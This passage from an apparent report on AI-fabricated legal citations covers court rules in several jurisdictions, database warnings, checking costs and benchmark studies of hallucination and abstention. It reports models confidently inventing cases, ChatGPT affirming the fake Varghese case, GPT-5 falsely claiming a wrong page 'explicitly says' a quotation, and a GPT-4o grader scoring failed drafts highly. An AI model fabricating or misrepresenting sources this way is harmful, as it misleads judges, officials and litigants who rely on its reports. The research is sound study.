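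California has binding rules, but mostly for court staff. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) gave every state court that allows generative AI until 15 December 2025 to adopt a policy on it. The policy must require staff to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI material and correct any hallucinations. Judges have the same duty in work other than deciding cases. When they decide cases, a separate standard provides only that they "should" take those steps. A judge who signs a ruling that a court attorney drafted with a chatbot is therefore only advised to check it, although the attorney was required to.

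The standard also covers AI material that other people prepare on a judge's behalf. That probably includes a law clerk's memo, but a lawyer's proposed order is a less clear case. The standard applies to a judge "using generative AI", and the commissioner in *Campos and Munoz* may not have known that AI was involved in the draft. Neither the rule nor the standard makes anyone responsible for checking compliance.

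In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has published a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers how judges use AI, what safeguards apply and how the judiciary keeps its approach under review. A litigant who suspects a problem can use it to find out what the judge should have done, though its publication does not prove that judges follow the safeguards.

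Indian courts have placed stricter duties on tax officials, though usually after a particular office made a mistake. The Gujarat High Court threatened contempt for breaches of the state's instructions on AI, a penalty that the American guidance lacks. The Bombay High Court required the tax office to show KMG Wires any precedents before relying on them, but only in that case.

### Rules for lawyers and litigants

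American courts have tried two main approaches with filings. One is to make people disclose that they used AI, and the other is to make them vouch for their citations. Judge Cronan, a federal judge in New York whom Grassley praised in his speech, combines them by requiring lawyers to disclose any AI use and certify that they personally reviewed the filing for accuracy.

New York's state courts decided not to require disclosure of AI use in court papers. Their advisory committee argued that signing a court paper already certifies that it contains nothing fictitious, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026). The New York State Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), in force since 1 June, adopts that view and includes a model rule that each court may use. The rule says that anyone who uses AI to prepare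 a court paper must review it carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated cases or statutes, and that their signature certifies they have done so.

Several local courts in Florida had set their own requirements for disclosing AI use. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) replaced these with a single rule from 15 June and barred local courts from making new ones. Anyone who signs a filing, whether or not they used AI, now represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The signer vouches that there are "good grounds" for the filing only to the best of their knowledge, but the statement about authorities has no such qualification. A person who files a chatbot's false citation therefore breaks the rule even if they honestly believed it. Possible penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

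According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, Connecticut's judges also adopted a rule in June requiring people to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, and a violation can end their case.

The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) is more specific than Florida's rule. Signers would confirm that "the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". That wording covers a real case with an invented holding, which Florida's "accurately cited" may or may not cover. But a comment on the Texas proposal excludes disputes about how to interpret a real authority. The lawyer in *Contreras* who misread California's definition of abuse could probably have called the misreading a matter of interpretation.

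The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeal court based in Denver, posted the newest rule on 20 November 2026. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human verified every cited authority and quotation. If they break the rule, the court can make them pay some of the other side's legal fees, dismiss the appeal or refuse to consider the affected argument, so a client could lose a good argument because their lawyer cited a fake case.

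| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal guidance | Nobody, though it advises judges and staff | Independent verification of AI output | Interim, with more guidance expected |
| California court policies | Court staff, and judges outside their rulings | Reasonable steps to verify AI output | In force |
| California standard for rulings | Nobody, though it advises judges | The same steps | In force |
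| New York model rule | AI users in courts that adopt it | Careful review, certified by signature | Available since June |
| Florida rule | Everyone who signs a filing | Authorities that exist and are accurately cited | In force |
| Connecticut rule | People who file AI-produced material | Independent verification | Issued in June |
| Texas proposal | Everyone who signs a filing | No fabricated citations, quotations or holdings | Expected on 1 October, but final approval unclear |
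| Tenth Circuit rule | Everyone who files | Certified human verification | Starts in January 2027 |

The New York, Florida and Texas texts do not provide for routine citation checks, so a judge or an opponent still has to notice a violation.

The texts also differ on proposed orders. In Florida and Texas the duty falls on the person who signs a filing, but the judge normally signs a proposed order. New York's model rule requires a careful review of any document that a lawyer prepares "for submission to a court", so it seems to cover proposed orders. Elsewhere, courts may have to depend on judges to check them, as Georgia's Supreme Court urged judges to do in *Payne*.

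Nicole Black, a New York lawyer who writes about legal technology, thinks the new rules are pointless. In *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, Black (2026) argues that lawyers always had to read their sources and that careless lawyers should face existing penalties. She calls AI citations a problem of competence, not technology. She writes that lawyers also misquoted cases before AI, but courts tended to treat those errors as innocent slips.

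She is probably right about experienced lawyers. Maxwell, the Nevada County prosecutor, had already declared under penalty of perjury that her answer in Kjoller's case was true, and another certificate might not have made her look up the cases. But most of the American cases in Charlotin's database involve people without lawyers, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a precedent. A plain sentence on a court form could help some of them. Florida's rule also spares people from learning a different disclosure requirement for each local court.

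### Warnings in Westlaw and Lexis

Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, add notices to court decisions that discuss invented citations so that readers do not mistake those citations for law. On Westlaw, the notice appears within a day or two. According to UNC Law Library, it describes the citations as "likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and explains that links are unavailable. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark, alongside a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". It also planned to let readers jump to the first suspected citation and see what is wrong with it.

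The databases must also avoid linking an invented case to a real one with the same number. For example, a judge's opinion might condemn a citation to the invented *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, whose Westlaw number belongs to a real case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. If the software linked that number to *Dolberry*, a hurried reader could take the link as proof that *Tinch* exists. The link might also add the opinion to the list of later decisions citing *Dolberry*, which lawyers use to judge whether the case is still good law.

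Both databases have occasionally made such links. Lexis's new system is meant to "quarantine" suspected citations so that its software cannot link them to anything.

The warnings help only after someone has found the problem. Westlaw also assumes in its warning that a party or lawyer used the AI, and adds that the citations are "not attributable to the Court". That would be wrong for an opinion like the one in CorMedix, where the judge's own intern had used ChatGPT.

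### How well software finds false citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Who Checks the Citations?* tested whether AI can find errors made by AI. Better models may not remove the need for checking. When the researchers gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT, the share of false citations fell from about 25% in the earliest models to 1.23% in a 2024 version, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document.

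For the main test, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 AI-written summaries of rulings, most of them wrong. The systems they tested could search CourtListener and the web, and had to find the false passages in 390 of the 1,300 excerpts.

The table shows the share of errors that three of the six systems found. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the Opus 4.8 model here.

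| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Name and number from different cases | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% | 19% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Misrepresented ruling | 83% | 66% | 60% |

GPT-5 found 84% of the errors but raised many false alarms. For every 100 errors in the excerpts, it would flag about 207 passages, 84 with errors and 123 without. Claude Code would flag about 83, of which 63 would have errors. A court that wants to miss as few errors as possible might prefer GPT-5, but its clerks would have to check many citations that turn out to be correct. The proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary filings, because most contain far fewer errors than these excerpts.

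Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener. Of the 132 correct citations missing from it, Gemini flagged 66% as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 elsewhere, for example in other opinions that cited the same case. Page numbers were also hard to check because free copies of rulings often lack them.

The perfect scores for nonexistent citations are less impressive because the researchers made up those citations using series of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". Chatbots usually invent cases in real series, like the Kansas case with a plausible Westlaw number. The citations with mismatched names are closer to what happens in court, and GPT-5 found all of those too.

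Checking whether a real case supports a claim is harder. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave fourteen model configurations a passage of legal text and the source it cited, and asked whether the source supported the passage. About 2,000 of the citations came from court opinions and about 750 from briefs. Verma created errors by replacing the cited case or changing only the page.

| Change to the citation | Errors found in court opinions | Errors found in briefs |
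|---|---|---|
| An unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case from the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Another page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

Models often accepted a wrong page because it dealt with the same general subject. In one example, a brief quoted a 1993 ruling for the principle that courts must read statements in context. Verma replaced the correct page with one about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted it and falsely claimed that the page "explicitly says" something close to the quotation. GPT-5 invented an explanation of this kind for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed. A clerk who read only the explanation would have become more confident in a bad citation.

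Catching many of these mistakes did not require legal judgment. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage with a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have found the problem. Verma also told the models to confirm that quoted words appeared on the page. With that instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 found 77% of the wrong pages in briefs instead of 54%, and its false alarm rate rose only from 5% to 7%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's false alarm rate tripled to 37%.

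A wrong page number is often a minor error, since the case may support the claim a few pages later. Verma's test therefore measures whether models check the cited page closely. It is a less direct measure of whether they would detect that the CorMedix opinion stated the opposite of the actual outcome in all three cases. It also leaves out statutes and regulations, which matter most to agencies. Companies have replaced several of the models in both studies, so current tools may do better.

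### Why a spot check is not enough

A busy clerk may be tempted to look up a few citations and trust the rest. Suppose an order has 20 citations, two of them fake, and the clerk checks three at random. The chance that all three are real is:

18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 ≈ 0.72

The clerk would find at least one fake only 28% of the time, or 15% of the time if the order contained just one.

| Citations checked out of 20 | Chance of finding a fake if there are two | Chance if there is one |
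|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 15% |
| 5 | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 76% | 50% |
| 16 | 97% | 80% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

If a list of authorities contains two fakes, checking half the list misses both almost a quarter of the time, so someone should confirm that every authority in an order exists. Finding one fake is also a good reason to examine the other authorities more closely. In the Lacey brief, for example, the two fakes Wilner found first were only some of the errors.

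Random samples help estimate how often an office cites fake law. If an auditor looked up 300 randomly chosen citations from a tax office's decisions over a year and found no fakes, probably fewer than 1% of that year's citations would be fake. But a taxpayer with one of those decisions would still not know whether its citations were real.

Reading every source to see whether it supports the order takes much longer than confirming that it exists. If looking up a case takes one minute and reading the relevant passage takes ten, a clerk needs 20 minutes to confirm that 20 cases exist and another three hours and 20 minutes to read the passages. When there isn't time for that, it makes sense to start with the authorities that the result depends on.

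### What each check costs and what it would have caught

| Check | Main cost | Errors it would probably have caught | Errors it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | A signature, if the person has already checked | Some by people who did not know that chatbots invent cases | Those by judges, arbitrators and tax officers, whom the filing rules do not cover |
| Attached copies of sources | Finding and saving every source | Invented cases in *Shahid*, *Campos and Munoz*, *Contreras*, the Montreal award and KMG Wires | Misrepresentations, if nobody reads the copies |
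| Automatic lookup | Database access and false alarms | The same invented cases | Most errors in the CorMedix opinion and *Fivehouse* |
| Second reader | Hours of skilled work | Misrepresentations in the CorMedix opinion and *Payne* | Anything the reader assumes a colleague has checked |

Certification requires the least work from courts because the person filing does the checking. It also makes punishment simpler, since a judge does not have to decide whether the person meant to deceive anyone. But it is the least effective of the four at preventing errors, because people can sign without looking anything up. Renfer had meant to check his brief in *Fivehouse* but signed it without doing so.

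Attached copies are harder to fake, provided they come from a database. In *Mata*, the judge ordered copies of the cases, and the lawyers gave him excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Wingate's staff now avoid this by printing every case from Westlaw. The Montreal arbitrator could not have attached database copies of his five sources. Attaching copies mostly takes staff time for an office with a Westlaw subscription, but people without one might have to pay for each document.

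Automatic lookup is the easiest way to confirm that every cited case exists. It could also search the sources for each quotation, which would have exposed the invented sentences in the CorMedix opinion and *Fivehouse*. If the lookup ran whenever a court posted a decision, no clerk would have to remember to run it, so it would also cover drafts posted before review, as Neals and Wingate said theirs were. Three federal appeal courts already use AI to screen tens of thousands of filings for compliance with their procedural and technical rules, according to InternetUA, and a citation check could perhaps be added to that screening. A person would still need to review whatever the software flags.

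A second reader is the most expensive check, but a careful person is currently the best protection against citing a real case that does not support the ruling. The reader has to open the sources. Two tribunal members signed the *Buckeye Trust* decision, and the second apparently caught nothing. An office could ask the reader to initial each source after reading it, which would at least show the next person which sources had been checked.

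In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer can check citations at no expense to the court. California's Court of Appeal gave lawyers a financial reason to do so in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). Verma recounts that the court refused to make the lawyer who had cited fake cases compensate the other side, because the other side had not reported them. A tax office has no opposing lawyer to check citations, so it has to pay someone to do it or rely on software.

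## What tests show about models and missing law, 2024–2026

Court records can't show how often models produce false citations, because nobody counts the times a chatbot gave an official the right statute. Researchers can measure the rate by asking models questions with known answers. Some also ask about law that does not exist, in which case the model should abstain by saying that it does not know or has found no authority.

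### The first large tests

The first large test, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), questioned four general-purpose models about 15,000 US federal cases. The models had no database to search. Some questions were simple, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. Others asked for a quotation, or for the year the Supreme Court overruled the case.

ChatGPT 4 was wrong on 58% of questions with an answer on record, and Meta's Llama 2 was wrong on 88%. When asked whether two rulings agreed with each other, the models did little better than guessing.

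The models did best when asked whether a case existed, but this was partly because they tended to say yes about any case, as ChatGPT did when Steven Schwartz asked it about the cases he cited in *Mata*.

Most of the models also accepted false assumptions. When asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a precedent it had never overruled, they often gave one. Llama 2 usually rejected such assumptions, but often by denying that a real case or judge existed.

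All four models were overconfident, and their confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed checking. ChatGPT 4 made the fewest errors but was less well calibrated than ChatGPT 3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy less closely.

Legal publishers offered retrieval, in which a tool searches legal documents before answering, as the remedy. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three such commercial tools for *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered the questions in advance so they could not select the ones the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it.

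Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles written by its publisher's lawyers, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database.

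These percentages are now out of date, and LexisNexis had released a new version of its tool before the results came out. But people still trust such tools too much. Demir mentions a New York federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

### Why models guess

In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

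They trace such errors to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns from a huge body of text. It learns spelling easily because the same patterns recur, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

The proof compares writing statements with the easier task of judging them. Suppose someone shows the model a mixture of statements, half of them true and half false, and it has to sort them. Kalai and colleagues show that, apart from some small corrections:

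error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is right, so it is wrong about half the time. Its error rate when writing dates is about twice its error rate when judging them, so nearly every date it writes for such a birthday will be wrong.

A case citation is a similar kind of fact, because the parties' names don't predict the volume or page. Thousands of later opinions may cite a landmark ruling, while an ordinary trial court decision may appear in the training text once or not at all. The results from Dahl and colleagues fit this account. Models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases, more on appeals court cases and the most on trial court cases. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply among the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases.

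In the second stage, developers train the model further and could teach it to admit ignorance. But most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right precedent. Under this scoring, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and taking points away for errors. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect to score:

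*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If the required confidence is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. The model with a 30% chance would lose six points on average by guessing, so it does better to abstain.

Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a search sometimes finds nothing useful and the model still has to respond.

Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which has to make these training decisions. Their argument about scoring is convincing, but they did not measure how much changing the tests would reduce guessing. The minimum error rate applies only to the first stage of training. A model could later learn to answer "I don't know" to everything, which would make it useless but would stop it from inventing cases.

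### Recalling a citation and checking one

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on 23,646 questions based on 1,000 US court opinions, again without a search tool. For some questions, the model had to read a description of a legal problem and list the authorities the court had cited. For others, it had to check a citation or case given in the question.

| Task | Lowest and highest score out of 100 |
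|---|---|
| List the authorities the court cited | 0.06–6.80 |
| Complete a partial list | 0.83–6.35 |
| Find and correct citation errors | 41–76 |
| Identify a case from an anonymous description | 35–74 |
| Decide whether a named case is the right one | 67–96 |

On tasks that required naming a case, 20 of the 21 models gave a specific case or citation in more than 94% of their low-scoring answers, rather than declining to answer.

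Some of the answers that Chen and colleagues call misleading may be real, relevant cases that the judge did not cite. An experienced lawyer working from memory would probably also score badly, because two courts can cite different precedents to resolve the same question.

The high scores for checking are hard to interpret too. A small Mistral model scored 96 at deciding whether a named case was the right one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70. The small model is unlikely to have learned more case law, so its score may partly reflect a tendency to reject any case it is given.

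Chen and colleagues also told three small models not to guess when uncertain about a citation. Among low-scoring answers, the share that named a specific authority fell from 100% to 63% for a Llama model and from 90% to 70% for a Qwen model, but only from 100% to 98% for a Mistral model. None of the three became better at finding the right citation. An official who adds "do not guess" to a request may therefore get fewer invented cases, but the effect depends heavily on the model.

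### Famous laws and obscure ones

Models can be very good at citing one law and very bad at citing another on the same subject. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three freely available models which article of a data protection law governs a given matter, such as sending personal data abroad. The test compared the European Union's GDPR, which has 99 articles and a vast literature, with Saudi Arabia's much newer Personal Data Protection Law, which has 43 articles.

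| Model | Correct article, GDPR | Correct article, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% |

The models gave a wrong Saudi article in 60% to 77% of their answers to these questions. Alrajeh calls all such answers fabrications, although a real article on another subject is misrepresented rather than invented. The instructions allowed the models to say that they were unsure or that no such article existed.

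Each question came in Arabic and English, and the language made little difference to how reliable the citations were.

Some questions had no correct article. For example, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach appears in the regulations issued under the Saudi law, not in the law itself. When Alrajeh asked which article of the law set deadlines of this kind, the models named an article in six of nine answers. In two of four answers, they also described the contents of Article 32, which Saudi Arabia has repealed. These samples are tiny, but the mistake matters for agencies because their officials have to cite the text that gives them a power or sets a deadline.

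The models gave a confidence score with each answer, and the score was at least 0.80 for 91% of the fabrications. The average score was 0.91 for fabrications and 0.95 for correct answers, so an official could not have told them apart by trusting only confident answers.

Because of limits on free use, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers, including 55 from Gemini. The gap between the two laws is still far too large to be due to chance, but the percentages for Gemini are much less certain. A paid model might do better on Saudi law, though a small agency may well use the free ones.

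Dahl and colleagues had found smaller differences within the United States. The models did best on federal appeal courts covering places such as New York, Pennsylvania and California, and generally worse on those in the middle of the country. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers usually consider the most influential. How often a court's rulings appear in the training text may explain much of this pattern, but apparently not the D.C. Circuit result.

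### Real laws that do not support the claim

In Colombia, about one in three of 3,152 judicial employees told the courts' governing body they had used AI. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, without web search, on 1,042 questions that legal experts had reviewed.

On multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Written answers were much less reliable. The researchers examined 5,140 citations with a law, article or ruling number in the answers to 350 questions:

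- 53.2% were correct
- 45.2% pointed to a real norm that did not support the claim
- 1.6% pointed to nothing

GPT-5.4 cited the right legal norm 90.3% of the time, and a Nemotron model 23.1% of the time. Even at GPT-5.4's rate, a ruling with 20 citations would contain about two wrong ones.

GPT-5.4 also classified the answers, including its own. A legal expert and two students checked a sample without seeing its classifications, and agreed with it in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. GPT-5.4 rated the overall quality of its own answers lower than the human team did, so there is no sign of bias towards its own answers.

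The percentages imply roughly 2,400 bad citations in the Colombian test, about 80 of them to norms that do not exist. A clerk who checked only whether each norm existed would have missed the other 2,300 or so.

A clerk who opened the sources might still miss some wrong citations, because a wrong source is often about the right subject. In the Saudi test, 40% of the wrong citations on answerable questions were within three articles of the correct one. A clerk who looked one up might find a rule about personal data and assume it applied.

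Retrieval can make this kind of error more convincing by attaching a link to a genuine ruling. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer in which Westlaw's tool cited the US Supreme Court's *Robers v. United States* on how to calculate what a fraudster has repaid. The court did rule on that question, but it decided the opposite. According to another answer, Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court ruling, which no state court can do. Lawyers would probably notice that mistake at once, but they would have to read *Robers* to notice the first one.

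How well an answer addresses the question is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. In the Colombian test, an automatic relevance score had almost no correlation with correctness across 11,055 written answers.

Asking several models and taking the most common answer did not work well. When models got a Colombian multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

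A model can also grade exams poorly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take parts of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. For the written part, each model had to draft a ruling. Unlike human candidates, the models had access to statutes and earlier decisions.

All three failed, and the human examiners gave each of them 0 out of 30 for its use of legal provisions. Some of the drafts cited articles that do not exist or misapplied real ones. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the drafts, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it awarded each draft 28 out of 30 in the same category. The human examiners had also found the drafts convincing at first, and changed their minds only on closer reading.

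The Polish test used three drafts and a model from 2024, while the Colombian team used a newer model and had it classify each citation separately. The Colombian result suggests that a model can be a useful checker if people first test it against human experts. An office that just asks a chatbot whether a draft looks right has no such evidence that the chatbot's answer is reliable.

### Removing the right precedent

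Most legal tests for models include the correct answer among the options, but officials often search for a precedent without knowing whether a suitable one exists. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) tests what models do when there is none.

Demir started with the 5,314 questions set aside for testing in CaseHOLD, a collection of multiple-choice questions taken from US court opinions. When judges cite a case, they often add a note in brackets giving its holding, which is what the court decided on a point of law. Each CaseHOLD question removes that note and offers the original holding alongside four similarly worded holdings from other cases.

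Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings was correct. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option the right answer. The other 3,644 questions kept their correct holding.

Six of the ten models tested were generative models, the kind behind ordinary chatbots. The other four were decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

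| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
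| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

In one question, a court had cited *In re Bernal* while explaining why it should not supply a remedy that only looked better in hindsight. Demir replaced the holding with one from another case about a remedy that someone had not pursued in time. All six generative models chose the replacement, and three of the four decision models abstained.

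Jev was the most cautious model, but on questions that had a correct answer, it abstained about a quarter of the time and often chose the wrong holding. Demir's figures imply that, across all 5,314 questions, Jev chose a wrong holding about 18% of the time and Gemini about 19%, so Jev's extra caution hardly reduced wrong citations.

Combining two models worked better. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of the questions and added about 1% to the cost. But the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Half the wrong citations remained because both models had made the same mistake, as models often did in the Colombian test.

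A court might accept many unnecessary checks to avoid one wrong citation in a ruling, but a lawyer using the tool for early research might not. Demir knows of no study that measures how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check.

The test is also easier in some ways than office work. Its instructions include a warning that there might be no right answer, while someone who asks a chatbot for "three cases in support" implies that three exist. Every option in the test is a real holding, so the model has no opportunity to invent a case.

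In other ways, the test may make models look worse than they would be in practice. The models could not search for the cited case or read it. Most of the generative models were small, cheap versions, and Demir ran them at their lowest reasoning settings. More reasoning might help, although Demir cites an earlier study of twenty datasets in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining.

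### What the results imply for newer models

None of these legal tests included the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The four tests from 2026 also gave the models nothing to search, so a newer model with a legal database might do better.

A more expensive model is not reliably more cautious. In Demir's test, Mistral Small cost more than three times as much per question as GLM 5.3 Flash but chose a holding slightly more often when none was right.

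A model that answers more legal questions correctly can also give more false answers, if it guesses more often when it lacks the answer. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 20 would give 12 false answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly but guesses wrongly on 10% of the other 60 would give six.

A model's guessing rate therefore matters most on subjects it has learned little about. On the GDPR, even the free models in Alrajeh's test rarely had to guess. But a tax officer who wants a precedent for an unusual way of calculating income may be asking for one that doesn't exist. If so, any case the model cites in support will be invented or misrepresented.

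The Colombian results suggest that the best models cite the right law much more often than weaker ones, but Liu and colleagues found that false citations did not fall steadily across versions of ChatGPT. An office that switches to a newer model would have to retest it on its own area of law and include some questions that have no answer.

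## How a model should handle statutes, precedents and regulations

Suppose an officer in the imaginary town wants to tow a car from a private driveway and asks a chatbot which section of the Parking Act allows it. A good answer would be that the Act has no such section and that the closest one, section 12, covers only public roads. It would include a link to the official text. The officer would have no section to cite in the notice but would know that the tow may be illegal.

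Many of the false citations in official papers probably began with a similar request, and the chatbot supplied a citation anyway. The table lists eight things a model should do to prevent this or limit the damage.

| Behaviour | Failure it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a source before citing it, and link to the official text | Citing a nonexistent case from memory | Vijayawada order |
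| Mark recalled citations as unverified, in the citation itself | A warning that stays behind in the chat window | Outline for the Lacey brief |
| Quote only from retrieved text | Invented quotations from real rulings | CorMedix opinion |
| State the jurisdiction, the date and any repeal | Law that is out of date or applies elsewhere | Repealed article in the Saudi test |
| Say plainly when a search finds no authority | An invented case in place of "none" | KMG Wires |
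| Treat citations from the user as unchecked | Repeating a fake from someone else's document | *Twigg* |
| Recheck the source when challenged, adding nothing from memory | Defending a fake case | *Varghese* |
| Check every authority in an official decision | Fake cases in a signed order | *Payne* |

### How these would work

Most of the other behaviours depend on the lookup. The link should lead to the law itself, because an article about a case can be wrong, as the Reddit article on *Twigg* was. When a search finds nothing, the model should name the database it used, as in "not found on CourtListener". It should not say that the law does not exist, because free databases have gaps.

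A warning that a citation is unverified has to stay with it when someone copies the text. Icons, colours and notes at the bottom of the screen usually disappear when pasted into a draft. A few plain words inside the citation, such as "NOT CHECKED" after the case name, would be copied too. With that label, the lawyers at K&L Gates would have seen that nobody had verified the research in the outline they received.

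Careless officials might leave "NOT CHECKED" in an order. The *Buckeye Trust* order went out with a drafting note still in it, and the Amritsar tax notice with an AI tool's suggestions. But a taxpayer who received an order with those words in it would know what to look up. Anyone who deleted the words without checking could no longer say that they had no warning.

Software can enforce the rule on quotations by searching the retrieved source for the quoted words and removing any quotation it does not find. The assistant in the Los Angeles debt experiment did this with quotations from case files.

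A model sometimes needs to ask the user a question to get a date or jurisdiction right. When someone asks about the deadline for a US federal appeal, the model should ask whether a federal agency is a party, or give both deadlines and explain when each applies.

A model asked to edit a document should not change its citations. Maxwell, the Nevada County prosecutor, said she had not known that AI editing could add fake ones. If a judge asks a model only to make the wording of a lawyer's proposed order clearer, and the model cannot find two of the cases cited, it should also flag them.

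When a user doubts a citation, a model can err by defending or replacing it. ChatGPT told Steven Schwartz that *Varghese* was real. National's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* describes how the tool instead apologises and produces something else just as confidently. In both cases the model answers without looking anything up. It should search again and show the text, or withdraw the citation. Adding details from memory makes the error worse, as it did when Munoz's lawyer defended *Twigg* with two more false citations and a date.

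For an official decision, the model should give the person signing it a list of every authority, including those that came from the parties, with a link to each and the passage relied on. If one side has objected to a citation, as the mother's lawyer did in *Contreras*, the list should show the objection next to that citation.

### When to cite

A model may look up a source and still be unsure whether it supports a claim. Whether the model should cite the source depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review, in which a person checks a citation that was already right. Demir gives a model one point for each unnecessary review and *k* points for each wrong citation, so lower scores are better.

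Let *p* be the chance that the citation is right, meaning that the source exists and supports the claim. If the model cites it, the average cost is (1 − *p*) × *k*. If the model sends it to a person, the review is unnecessary only when the citation was right, so the average cost is *p*. Citing is better when:

(1 − *p*) × *k* < *p*, or *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1)

| Cost of a wrong citation (*k*) | Citing is better when *p* is above |
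|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

A model that is 80% sure of a source should cite it if *k* is 1, because citing loses 0.2 points on average and a review loses 0.8. If *k* is 10, citing loses two points on average, so a review is better. The test scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose leads to the same rule, and their 90% confidence requirement corresponds to a *k* of 9.

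The formula gives no penalty to a review that catches a mistake. If every review lost a point, the threshold would be 1 − 1/*k*. For *k* = 10 that is 0.90, so the difference hardly matters when wrong citations are heavily penalized.

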